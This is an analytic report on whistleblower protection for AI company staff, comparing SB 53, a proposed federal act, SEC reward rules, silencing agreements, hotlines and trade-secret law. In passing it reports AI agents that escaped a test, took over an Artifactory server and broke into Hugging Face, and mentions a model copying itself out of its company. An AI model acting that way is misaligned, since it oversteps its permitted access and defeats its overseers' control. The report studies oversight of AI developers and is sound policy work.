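The remaining gap is that the bill may not compensate workers for lost equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. If a court counted only salary as back pay, doubling it, as the bill provides, would only roughly replace the engineer's normal income. Someone who also lost shares from earlier years could end up far worse off.

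Gitau and colleagues accept that the bill probably already lets workers recover vested equity. Recovery is less certain for unvested shares, and one Californian court has held that stock options are not wages. Sayidali and colleagues want the bill to name the loss of equity as a form of retaliation. Employers could object that doubling the value of shares in a fast-growing private company might produce enormous awards based on guesswork. Congress could meet that objection by requiring the company to return the shares themselves and doubling only the salary.

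### Other proposed amendments

Gitau and colleagues also want courts to presume retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of that person making a report. California adopted a similar rule in a general employment law, SB 497. Such a presumption would have helped in cases like Ryan Beiermeister's at OpenAI, where outsiders have little evidence beyond the timing. OpenAI could still have tried to prove that it dismissed her for another reason.

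Many foreign staff have a further reason to stay silent, because they need their employer's sponsorship to remain in the United States. Under the proposed amendments, withdrawing that sponsorship because of a report would count as retaliation. A worker who made a credible case could stay and work for up to two years, with extensions while her complaint was pending. This seems one of the most useful proposals, since winning in court helps a worker much less if she has already had to leave the country.

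The proposed penalties are more debatable. A company could owe up to 1% of its worldwide revenue for each violation, which is up to $100 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue. That would be a much stronger deterrent than California's $10,000 penalty. Individual managers who deliberately retaliated could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years in serious cases. But a manager who fears prison may be less willing to admit a mistake and reinstate someone, which could make some disputes harder to settle.

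Gitau and colleagues would also protect people who go public after other channels fail, or when a danger is serious and imminent. Their proposal is close to the EU Directive's rule and would exclude classified information. They call protection for public disclosure unprecedented in American law, but the 1980 asbestos statute already protects school employees who tell the public about a problem.

### How the laws compare

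The table compares SB 53's special sections with New York's general law and Grassley's bill. The defence-bill amendment would offer nearly the same protection as Grassley's bill.

| | SB 53 (in force) | New York's Section 740 (in force) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents at frontier developers | Current and former employees and contractors in any industry | Current and former employees and contractors who report AI problems at almost any business |
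| What they can report | Breaches of SB 53, or dangers from a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Any breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | AI security lapses, AI-related breaches of federal law, or a poor response to a substantial and specific danger |
| Internal reports | Protected, with an anonymous channel at large developers | Protected, and usually expected first | Protected, but no channel required |
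| External reports | Attorney General or a federal authority | Public bodies | Regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General or Congress |
| Main remedies | Temporary court orders and legal fees, with damages probably available | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees and sometimes punitive damages | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensation and legal fees |
| Forced arbitration | Allowed | Not addressed | Banned |

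## What does experience in other industries show?

The laws written for AI workers are too new to have a track record, so the best evidence on which rules work comes from finance, tax, health care and aviation. The evidence is strongest for cash rewards for whistleblowers. Penalties for agreements that silence workers have a long enforcement record, but little is known about how many people spoke up because of them. The evidence is weakest for the provisions that codes usually contain, such as a speak-up policy or a confidential reporting line.

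### Thirty famous whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied 30 cases of people reporting wrongdoing in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They drew the cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a non-profit in Washington. They typically spent one and a half to three hours per case reading interviews and press reports. For each case, they filled in 58 fields about the person, the employer, the wrongdoing, each step of the reporting and the likely motives. Where the sources lacked the information, they gave a range, so "57–67%" means 17 of the 30 certainly fit and up to three more might.

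Employers unfairly dismissed 20–30% of the whistleblowers in the sample, and at least four people received death threats. Before reporting, at least 43% had feared retaliation and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on what they said. A duty to investigate and reply might ease that doubt.

Half of the 30 whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported outside it. This suggests that internal channels often fail, though the sample exaggerates the problem because whistleblowers rarely become well known when a manager quietly fixes the problem they reported.

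At least 87% of the whistleblowers seem to have had moral motives, and 27% had financial ones. Only four of them used a legal process that could have paid them, so these figures don't show how most would have responded to a reward. Beri and Baker recommend rewards, but they rely mainly on other research, including a review of experiments in which people reported more often when they were paid to. The same review found conflicting evidence on whether payment weakens people's moral reasons for reporting.

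Anonymity is even harder to judge from these cases. Only four people sought it, and two of them were later identified. But people who report anonymously and are never identified are unlikely to appear on a list of notable whistleblowers.

The paper acknowledges its limits. It covers only reports that eventually succeeded and includes no one who saw the same thing and kept quiet, so the data can't show why some people report or why some reports succeed. With only 30 cases, the true retaliation rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, even if the sample had been drawn at random from all whistleblowers. The true rate is probably lower than the paper's figure, since retaliation helps make a case newsworthy. The study is useful for identifying the obstacles whistleblowers face, but it provides little evidence about which remedy works best.

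### The American reward programme

The SEC, the American securities regulator, runs the best-known reward programme, which Congress created in 2010. A person who voluntarily gives the SEC original information can claim a reward if it leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in sanctions. The reward is 10–30% of the money the SEC collects, paid from a fund financed by lawbreakers' penalties. Outsiders such as investors and competitors can also claim.

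According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the SEC can raise a whistleblower's award percentage if her information was especially significant, if she helped investigators, or if she used her company's internal channel. It can lower the percentage if she delayed reporting or took part in the misconduct. The SEC cut eight awards for delay that year and four for involvement. One whistleblower who had saved its staff a great deal of time received nothing at first, because the SEC had not yet collected any money.

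The SEC's yearly whistleblower awards vary widely. It awarded $255 million to 47 people in the 2024 fiscal year and about $60 million to 48 people in 2025. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) gives a 2026 total of more than $158 million, for 65 people. These totals are a weak measure of how well the programme works, because a single case accounted for $98 million of the 2024 total and awards often come years after the tip.

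The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) records that 27 of the 47 people who received whistleblower awards that year had prompted a new investigation or examination, while the other 20 had helped with one already under way. About 62% of the recipients were insiders. Law360's *A Look At SEC, CFTC's Record Year For Whistleblower Awards* (2024) reports that whistleblowers are involved in about 42% of enforcement matters at the CFTC, which regulates futures and other derivatives. The US tax authority has collected about $7.9 billion from whistleblowers' tips since 2007 and paid $1.4 billion in awards. Officials would have found some of this wrongdoing anyway, so the amount collected is an upper limit on what the tips achieved.

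A programme that pays whistleblowers a share of sanctions also depends on the agency imposing them. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that SEC enforcement actions fell from 456 in the 2025 fiscal year to 348 in 2026, and that the money ordered came to only about $1.1 billion. Fewer sanctions now will mean fewer awards later, even if employees report as much as before. The SEC also has fewer people to read their reports. About 18% of its employees left amid recent workforce reductions, according to GAO's *Recent Workforce Reductions and Other Personnel Management Changes* (2026).

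### Do rewards bring in better reports?

The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales tried to measure how money affects whistleblowing in their 2010 paper *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* They examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, more than either auditors or the SEC did. In health care, employees exposed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. The economists attribute the difference to financial rewards. Health-care fraud often cheats the government, and a federal law called the False Claims Act lets a private person sue over such fraud and keep part of what the government recovers.

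Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so that comparison alone isn't conclusive. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos used a better test in their 2021 paper on cash-for-information programmes. American appeal courts have interpreted the False Claims Act differently, so whistleblowers have stronger incentives to use it in some regions than in others. Where the incentives were stronger, people filed more lawsuits, the government investigated them for longer, and a larger share ended in a settlement. If money had mainly attracted weak claims, that share should have fallen.

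In 2014 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England's regulatory arm advised against rewarding whistleblowers, saying there was no empirical evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports to regulators. The health-care figures were already difficult to reconcile with that claim, and the 2021 paper adds to the evidence against it.

A more serious doubt about applying this research to AI is that nearly all of it concerns fraud. Fraud victims lose money, and a court can order someone to pay it back. When the engineer's company skips its biological-weapons tests, nobody has lost anything yet. If the release was also lawful, there is no penalty to share with her.

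Some employers fear that rewards encourage staff to bypass internal channels. The SEC's rules are designed to prevent this. One of its largest awards in 2024, more than $37 million, went to someone whose persistent internal reports led the employer to investigate itself and admit wrongdoing. The SEC didn't reduce any awards in 2024 or 2025 because a whistleblower had interfered with a company's reporting system. That doesn't prove the fear is groundless, because an employee who never tries the internal channel can't interfere with it.

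### Penalising the silencing agreement itself

Among rules in other industries, SEC Rule 21F-17 comes closest to a remedy for the exit agreements that OpenAI used until 2024. It forbids any step "to impede an individual from communicating directly with the Commission staff" about a possible violation, including threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement (quoted in Arnold & Porter, 2024). The SEC can act on the wording of a contract before a company uses it against anyone.

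It brought 11 such cases in the 2024 fiscal year, a record. They show how inventive the wording can be:

- J.P. Morgan's securities business paid $18 million over settlements with hundreds of clients. The clients could answer the SEC's questions but could not contact it on their own initiative.
- The investment firm GQG made a former employee affirm that they had not reported anything to the authorities, and promise to withdraw any statement that might support an investigation. It paid $500,000.
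- Seven listed companies let people report but, among other things, made employees give up any reward. Their penalties ranged from $19,500 to almost $1.4 million.

An AI company could copy any of these clauses and still truthfully say that its staff may cooperate with regulators. A vague promise to respect whistleblowers' rights would not clearly forbid these clauses.

By September 2024 the SEC had brought 32 cases over attempts to impede reports and only five over retaliation. Contracts that impede reports are probably easier to police than retaliatory dismissals, because whether a dismissal is retaliation depends on the manager's motives. The SEC also can't reinstate a dismissed worker, although she can sue for reinstatement and double back pay herself.

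Enforcement has since become much rarer. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) notes that cases under the whistleblower rules were "conspicuously absent" from the 2025 results. In May 2026 the SEC fined the shoe retailer Foot Locker $148,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff waive their rewards. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, takes this as a clear message that the current leadership will keep enforcing the rule. That seems optimistic given one modest case, and Gibson Dunn contrasts the case with the sweeps of earlier years. The rule's text hasn't changed, but companies will also consider the chance of being caught when they decide how carefully to draft their contracts.

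The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026) that unenforceable agreements still discourage reports. For example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition regulator, has publicly said that contracts can't stop people talking to its investigators. However, it has no programme like the SEC's for penalising such contracts, and no power to protect or pay people who come forward. FTC officials told the GAO that some potential witnesses still refuse to talk, or limit what they say, because of what they have signed.

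Some agreements also require staff to tell the company about any contact with law enforcement. A witness can then cooperate with the FTC only if she warns her employer first, which gives the company time to prepare its answers. Such a clause would be especially harmful at an AI developer, because the regulator may need to see test records before anyone alters them.

OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, won't close a retaliation case if the settlement restricts the worker's right to speak to the government. This rule matters because most successful retaliation complaints end in a settlement. In 2023, 868 complaints settled, while OSHA found reasonable cause to believe an employer had retaliated in only 23 cases. Without the rule, a company settling a dispute about one danger could pay the worker to stay silent about later ones.

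The GAO interviewed four agencies and six organisations, which it chose for their experience rather than at random. Its findings can't be used to estimate how many people stay silent because of a contract. But the FTC's account is detailed and comes from officials who deal with these witnesses, so it is good evidence that the problem exists.

### What internal hotlines can do

Companies often prefer internal channels, and there is some evidence that these work. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch obtained records of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American listed companies from NAVEX, a firm that runs hotlines. They found in a 2020 paper that companies whose staff used the hotline more (by one standard deviation) had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and 20% lower settlements over the next three years.

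This is a correlation, and a well-managed company might both encourage reports and get into less trouble. Still, it is a reason to doubt that few hotline reports are a good sign. One group of specialists told the GAO that reports may increase after a company trains its staff, because more people know the channel exists. A regulator that criticised AI companies for receiving many reports would therefore give them a reason to make the channel harder to find.

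A reporting channel can also exist formally but deter people from using it. The GAO's interviewees described employers that could identify who had made a report by monitoring staff communications. One said that some organisations put a known retaliator in charge of receiving reports. Specialists generally thought that staff must know about a channel and trust its confidentiality. A code can most easily require that a channel exists, but outsiders will have the most difficulty checking whether staff trust it.

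### Speak-up rules in British codes, rulebooks and contracts

Britain has put speak-up rules into three kinds of document that resemble an AI code to different degrees.

The UK Corporate Governance Code is the most similar to an AI governance code. It says that a listed company's workforce should be able to raise concerns in confidence, and anonymously if they wish. The board should routinely review the arrangements and the reports, and make sure that concerns are investigated independently. A company can depart from this if it explains why. The Financial Reporting Council, which publishes the code, reviews how companies report on their compliance. These reviews can show whether a company claims to have a channel for raising concerns, but they are a poor way to learn whether staff trust it. The whistleblowing provision doesn't require companies to publish how many concerns they received or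 what happened to them.

Financial regulators went much further after the banking crisis. Since 2016 their rules have required larger banks and insurers to appoint a non-executive director as "whistleblowers' champion" and give the board a report at least once a year. Firms must tell British staff that they can go directly to the regulators. Their settlement agreements must state that nothing in them prevents a protected disclosure. These are regulatory duties, so a firm can't avoid them by explaining why it hasn't complied.

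In 2016 the chief executive of Barclays, Jes Staley, tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter about a senior recruit. The rule on whistleblowers' champions was already in force but didn't stop him. In 2018 the regulators fined him about £642,000 and required the bank to report to them every year on how it handled whistleblowing. Critics thought the penalty lenient because he kept his job, but it did punish the person responsible, which no AI code currently makes possible.

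The National Health Service in England protects staff who speak up partly through contracts. After a 2015 review found that staff who raised concerns about patient care often suffered for it, hospitals and other providers had to appoint Freedom to Speak Up guardians, whom staff can approach outside their line of management. The standard contract under which the health service buys care includes this duty. Governments or other large customers could do the same for an AI code by writing its commitments into their purchasing contracts.

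Staff use the guardians. Cases rose from about 7,000 in 2017–18 to more than 32,000 in 2023–24, while the share raised anonymously fell from about 18% to below 10%. The fall suggests growing trust, though the number of guardians also grew. Only about one case in five concerned patient safety, and many of the rest were about colleagues' behaviour.

Evaluators have been less enthusiastic than those figures might suggest. In 2022 a team led by Aled Jones reported that hospitals had implemented the role very unevenly and that many guardians had too little time for it. Guardians also can't overrule a chief executive or compensate a nurse who loses her job. In 2025 a government-commissioned review recommended abolishing the national office that supports the guardians. The experience suggests that a friendly, independent person is worth having because people become more willing to talk, but that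 someone else must have the power to act on what they say.

### Aviation's reward for admitting mistakes

Whistleblower programmes are usually designed for reporting someone else's misconduct, but US aviation has a system for people who want to report their own mistakes. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew have been able to send confidential accounts of errors and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The space agency NASA runs it for the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA can't punish anyone, and it removes identifying details before sharing what it learns.

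The FAA normally won't fine a pilot or suspend her licence for a violation it discovers by another route if she reported it to NASA within ten days. This leniency doesn't apply to deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or to someone who broke the rules in the previous five years. Aviation staff have filed well over a million reports. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports can't be used to measure how often a given mistake happens, but they can help identify a confusing runway sign or checklist before it causes a fatal accident.

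AI developers have similar events to learn from. In June 2026, OpenAI staff traced an alert about the company's escaping agents and let the test continue. People in that position have a reason to keep quiet afterwards. A promise of leniency could encourage them to come forward, but a cash reward for exposing wrongdoers would not, since they might be the ones exposed.

The aviation reporting system would need some changes to work for AI, however. The FAA can offer leniency because it could otherwise suspend pilots' licences. AI engineers need no licence, and the punishment they fear comes from their employer, so AI companies would have to promise not to discipline people for honest mistakes they report. They would also need a neutral body to receive the reports, as NASA does for aviation. The system would not deal with an executive who knowingly ignores a warning.

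### How many reports are weak or malicious?

Companies often worry that stronger protection will bring many bad reports. Regulators do receive many, but two people sent more than 14,000 of the roughly 24,980 tips the SEC received in the 2024 fiscal year, and about 12,000 of the 27,000 in 2025. The SEC can permanently bar people who repeatedly make frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five in 2025, but this power does not cover tips. The SEC also uses tests to block automated submissions. The tax authority has complained that hundreds of the claims it receives are pure speculation and cost far more to process than they are worth.

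False tips are more a nuisance for officials than a danger to honest companies. Beri and Baker point out that false reports undermine a law only if they succeed. A company that expects a fine whether or not it obeys the rules has less reason to obey them, but a false tip that an official discards does the company no harm. On this view, the quality of screening matters much more than the number of bad tips.

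Screening whistleblower reports requires staff. In 2024 the SEC's whistleblower office had 18 attorneys to handle matters such as award claims and calls, while another office sorted the tips. The EU's AI Office offers no rewards, which removes one reason for strangers to send it guesses. But when only three people receive the reports, two persistent correspondents could still send so many that a serious warning is missed.

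None of these figures measures how many reports are malicious, and thirty cases can't establish that number. But the cases suggest that malice is a bad reason to reject a report. At least a third of the whistleblowers in the sample seem to have held a grudge, and they had still found real wrongdoing. An engineer who dislikes her manager may be the first to notice that he skipped a test, and an investigator can check whether the test took place without judging her motives.

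### What carries over to a small industry

Most of this evidence comes from big organisations in big industries. The median employer in Beri and Baker's sample had about 38,000 staff. By contrast, only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, and many of their researchers know one another.

Retaliation is more frightening in a field with few employers. One specialist told the GAO that whistleblowers may expect some trouble at work but fear blacklisting more, because it keeps them out of their whole field. A bank employee who reports her employer can apply to hundreds of other banks, while an AI researcher might have five or six places to apply, and a reference from the company she reported may matter at all of them. Reinstatement and back pay don't undo blacklisting, which is a reason to think that protection alone will achieve less in AI than in finance.

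A reward paid as a share of a fine could compensate a whistleblower for a lost career, but only if the fine is large. The SEC's programme pays only when penalties total more than $1 million, so under its rules a tip that led to SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would earn nothing. Even a 30% share of that penalty would be $300,000, well under the median yearly pay reported for an Anthropic engineer. In Europe, 10% of a €300 million fine would be €30 million, but EU law offers AI whistleblowers no share. Beri and Baker argue that AI rewards may need to exceed the SEC's percentages, but California would have to raise its fines first.

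Anonymity is also harder to preserve in the AI industry. Before the SEC publishes an award, it removes the name of the case and usually the percentage, because these details could identify the whistleblower. This works when the case could involve any of hundreds of companies. If an AI regulator announced an award for information that a company hadn't finished testing a model for biological-weapons risks, people in the industry could probably guess the company quickly, and the company might then guess the person.

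Hotline statistics are also less useful for a single developer than for a large group of companies. Across 1,000 companies, more reports may well be a sign of health. But if six people at one developer reported a danger last year and three did this year, the drop could easily be due to chance. Officials would learn more from reading how the company dealt with each of the nine reports.

The approach behind Rule 21F-17 suits a small industry best. It doesn't require anyone to identify themselves, and it works before a dispute begins. The SEC oversees thousands of companies and can examine only some of their contracts, but a regulator supervising a dozen developers could request every standard employment, severance and settlement agreement and read them all in a few weeks. If someone with that power had done so at OpenAI, the exit terms might have come to light well before May 2024.

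## Can insiders report without exposing secrets or dangerous information?

Usually they can, if they report in confidence to a regulator. Most warnings about AI can be made without revealing many secrets, and European and American law both protect some reports that do contain them. Public warnings are much harder to make safe, because nobody can take back instructions for making a weapon or details of a security flaw after a newspaper has printed them.

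Companies have good reason to worry about leaks. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing more than 500 confidential files on the company's AI technology while secretly working with Chinese firms. A broad right to send documents outside the company could give a thief an excuse, and an honest employee might send the wrong file.

### What a warning has to contain

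Insiders never need to include a model's weights in a warning, because the AI Office can demand access to a model if officials want to test it. The engineer whose employer skipped its biological-weapons tests only has to name the tests and the release date. An official can then look for the missing results in the company's model report.

Insiders need to take more care when they report dangerous information. For example, if a tester sees a model produce a workable recipe for a pathogen, she can report the date and the name of the test but leave the recipe in the company's records. A qualified official can then ask to see it.

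Security weaknesses are harder to report safely, because a general complaint that monitoring is poor is easy to ignore, while a list of unmonitored servers would help an attacker. Sometimes the trade secret is itself dangerous, for instance if a company adopts a training method that makes its model's reasoning harder for people to read. According to the text Zacherl maintains, the EU code gives less readable reasoning as an example of what a model report should cover, so an employee who told the AI Office about the change would be revealing something the company should already have disclosed.

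### The EU code's "disgruntled employees"

The EU code commits companies to guard against insider threats. Its glossary defines these as both "hostile operations" by people or AI systems with access to sensitive resources and accidental leaks of a model. The examples include industrial spies, a model that copies itself out of the company, and "disgruntled employees". Under Measure 8.3, in the same chapter, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that a company does not retaliate against people who inform the authorities.

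Read carefully, these provisions don't conflict, because an honest report to the AI Office is not a hostile operation. But security staff have to act on suspicion, and a whistleblower can look like a thief until someone finds out where the documents went. Many whistleblowers are also disgruntled, including at least a third of those in Beri and Baker's sample.

The code's security measures would make a whistleblower easier to catch. Signatories train staff to recognise and report insider threats, carry out "periodic personnel integrity testing", and install software on all devices to detect suspicious activity. A company may replace any of these measures, but only with one that achieves the same objective. The code lists non-retaliation only as an example. If a security manager and a compliance officer disagreed about an engineer who had copied test records, the security manager could cite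 the firmer text. The drafters could have prevented this by stating that a protected disclosure is never an insider threat, and that companies may not use security monitoring to identify who has contacted the authorities.

The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows how easily security and safety work can conflict. According to Koch's *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), a commentary by campaigners for whistleblowers, Jasmine Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email that an IT error had made available to her, and reported this within minutes. Mikita Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". The researchers write in their letter that he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to ABC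 News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

If the letter is accurate, an employee can't rely on her own redactions to protect her. The company may disagree about which details are sensitive, or object to the conversation itself.

### What trade-secret law already permits

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers disclosures in court documents filed under seal. The immunity extends to contractors and consultants, including freelance testers. An employer that omits notice of this immunity from its confidentiality agreements can't recover double damages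 or legal fees from the employee under the Act.

The trade-secret immunity has several gaps. It requires a suspected violation of law, so it doesn't cover warnings about a danger that breaks no law. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body, and they find it unclear whether current whistleblower law would protect her. The immunity might not protect her either. The words "federal, state or local" also seem to leave out the AI Office in Brussels, so a Californian who reported a breach of the AI Act there might not be protected. And the immunity covers claims under trade-secret law but does not expressly cover claims for breach of a non-disclosure agreement.

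The immunity may not end a lawsuit quickly, either. In 2016 the insurer Unum sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. He invoked the immunity, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case at the outset because the court did not yet know what the documents contained or how he planned to use them. An engineer who takes only a few relevant pages will have a much easier time defending such a lawsuit than one who copies a whole drive.

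The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, is broader. A court must reject a company's claim if the person disclosed the secret to reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" and acted to protect the general public interest. Misconduct need not be illegal, so the exception might cover an employee who reveals that a company quietly abandoned its promised safety tests, even if no law required them. The exception also doesn't depend on who received the information. But it only defeats a trade-secret claim, so the company could still dismiss the employee.

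The Whistleblowing Directive also protects the insider for how she obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. She would be protected if she opened a document in a folder she normally uses, but not if she hacked into an executive's account. The American immunity doesn't excuse unlawful access either.

### How well officials keep secrets

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect confidential information, including trade secrets and source code. They may request only the data they strictly need, must secure it against cyberattacks, and must delete it when they no longer need it. EU officials also remain bound by professional secrecy after leaving their posts, which is important because they may go on to work for a competitor of a company they supervised.

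The EU code relies on the AI Office to keep model reports confidential. The office receives almost everything in a report, while the public summaries leave out commercial secrets and details whose release would weaken safeguards. California exempts covered employees' reports under SB 53 from its public records law, so a competitor can't obtain one through a records request.

These safeguards would not stop a determined hacker. In 2016 intruders broke into the SEC's filing system and read companies' announcements before publication, and traders made more than $4 million from the information. Hackers would find a collection of reports about weak security at every leading AI developer at least as tempting. This risk is a good reason for regulators to store few technical details. It gives companies little reason to object to whistleblowing in particular, since they already send the AI Office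 far more sensitive material.

### Regulators, legislators, lawyers and journalists

The legal protection and the risk of a leak depend heavily on whom an insider tells.

| Recipient | Trade-secret protection in the US | Trade-secret protection in the EU | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Immunity for confidential reports of suspected violations | Strong for reports of breaches | Hacking, or officials who misunderstand the warning |
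| Legislator | Probably the same immunity in private, but not for public testimony | Depends partly on national law | Legislators may publish what they learn |
| Lawyer | Immunity when reporting or investigating a suspected violation | Depends partly on national law | Weak computer security |
| Journalist | No special immunity | Protected under certain conditions | Nobody can withdraw the information |

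Legislators can draw attention to a danger that regulators have no power to address. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that Coxon would testify before the city council at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin, who had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward. New York's general whistleblower law can protect an employee's report to the council because its definition of public bodies includes elected local bodies. But a witness who revealed a trade secret at a public hearing would probably lose the federal immunity, because the disclosure wouldn't be confidential.

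Legislators also don't have to keep secrets as strictly as regulators do. Members of Congress can't be sued for what they say in legislative proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel relied on this protection to read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. An insider should therefore describe the danger without the technical details, because a legislator might publish whatever she hands over.

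A lawyer is usually the safest person to tell first, because lawyers owe their clients confidentiality and can advise on what to leave out. A lawyer can also pass on a report without naming its source, and the SEC requires anonymous whistleblowers who want a reward to use one. British law protects a worker who tells a lawyer about a danger while getting legal advice, if the disclosure meets the same public-interest test as other reports. Workers need their own lawyer, though, because the company's lawyers represent the company. A small law firm is also a poor place to store information that foreign intelligence services might want.

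Journalists can reach the public when everyone else has ignored a warning. Most can't judge whether a technical detail is dangerous, but good ones seek advice, a check that is missing when an insider posts from an anonymous social media account. In 2013, US intelligence officials asked *The New York Times* and ProPublica not to publish an article about the National Security Agency's work to defeat encryption. Both published it but removed some specific facts.

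A public warning doesn't have to contain secrets. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that American lawmakers called for new rules after an Anthropic researcher publicly said he feared AI would escape human control. A company can't plausibly call an opinion like that a trade secret, so it would need a non-disparagement agreement to stop staff from expressing it.

Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) argues that a warning should be protected whichever channel the insider uses. This is persuasive for warnings without sensitive details, but it goes too far for a report that describes a security flaw, because telling a regulator about the flaw is much less dangerous than posting it online.

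### Safer ways to deliver a report

Meeting an official in person can reduce the risk of a leak. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how countries could check each other's compliance with a treaty on advanced AI. It proposes a whistleblower programme in which AI staff have regular in-person contact with the inspectors. Employees could also view some of their employer's claims in confidence and point out false ones. In interviews, inspectors would ask only a narrow set of questions agreed in advance.

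Routine meetings would help hide the whistleblower. If every engineer saw an inspector twice a year, a manager couldn't tell which of them had reported a problem. The whistleblower also wouldn't need to copy files, because she could tell the inspector what to ask for. The AI Office could adapt this by interviewing a random selection of staff at each large developer. These interviews would cost far more than an online inbox, and either the company would have to agree to them or the law would have to require them.

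Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple but are unsure how well they would work. Much depends on how many people know about a violation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, so a secret shared by a whole project would be hard to keep. But a company could share the secret with only five trusted people, and AI may soon do much of the work that now requires hundreds. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems that do this work could be trained to report violations. A company could remove that training, but the people who removed it might report the company.

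*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* describes precautions for outside reviewers that would also suit inspectors. Inspectors could read documents in a secure room under escort, check equipment in and out, and leave a record of every file they opened. The paper cites a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020, or about a dozen a year, though companies may have missed others or not disclosed them.

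If the record of opened files shows that an inspector went straight to the results of one obscure test, the company may guess who told the inspector about it. Inspectors can make this harder by requesting a wider set of files, but they will then see more secrets than they need.

### Classified and government-run projects

These solutions work less well if a government classifies the research or runs the project itself. The Whistleblower Protection Act leaves out the main intelligence agencies, and it doesn't protect federal employees who make classified information public. The EU's Whistleblowing Directive doesn't change national rules on classified information. In the United States, someone who gives classified defence information to a journalist can go to prison under the Espionage Act, and courts have not accepted the public interest as a defence.

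American intelligence staff have a confidential route. They can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. In 2019, however, the acting director of national intelligence initially withheld a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, even though the inspector general had found it credible and urgent. Staff also risk losing the security clearances they need to work in the field, and courts rarely review the reasons for revoking a clearance.

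*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that a government-run AI project have a dissent channel that must resolve each safety concern, not just record it. A surrogate would argue the employee's case so that the employee could remain anonymous. A surrogate with the right clearance could discuss the evidence fully without anyone taking it outside the project.

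Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends an emergency channel modelled on CRITIC, a system American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. A faster warning wouldn't help much if the president was the one ignoring the danger, so the project would also need a body he did not control. She suggests a board that Congress authorises to approve or reject major decisions, such as training a new model.

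### Can officials judge a technical warning?

Some warnings take little expertise to check. An official can find out whether a company ran a promised test by asking for the results, and the AI Office already receives random samples from each relevant test. Claims that a test was badly designed or that a model was hiding its abilities are much harder to judge, because the company may employ hundreds of specialists who can argue that the employee is wrong.

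The EU code suggests that model evaluators have qualifications such as a relevant PhD or three years' experience, and that they get at least 20 business days to evaluate most risks. An official who had to repeat a test properly to check a warning might therefore need a month, by which time the model could be on sale. The AI Office's small staff and panel of 60 outside experts could probably do this for a few serious warnings a year, but not for dozens at once. California's Attorney General, who receives reports under SB 53, runs a law office and would probably have to bring in technical help.

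Outside experts improve the judgment but increase the number of people who know the secret. Officials can limit this exposure by running a test on the company's own premises and taking away only the result. Baker and colleagues describe options ranging from a yes-or-no answer about compliance to unlimited access to the details. The options that reveal less are more useful when an insider tells officials which test to run.

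### When the authorities do nothing

Confidential reporting to a regulator largely addresses companies' fears about leaking trade secrets and model weights, if the regulator has competent staff and good security. It doesn't help an insider whose warning the regulator ignores, misunderstands or has no power to act on.

Delay is part of the problem, since an authority may take months to tell an insider what it is doing about her report. Suppose an OpenAI employee had reported the agents' takeover of Artifactory on 5 July 2026. The agents began breaking into Hugging Face six days later. The Whistleblowing Directive would have let her go public at once if she reasonably believed that a breach of EU law posed an imminent danger to the public. But she would have had to make that legal judgment under great pressure.

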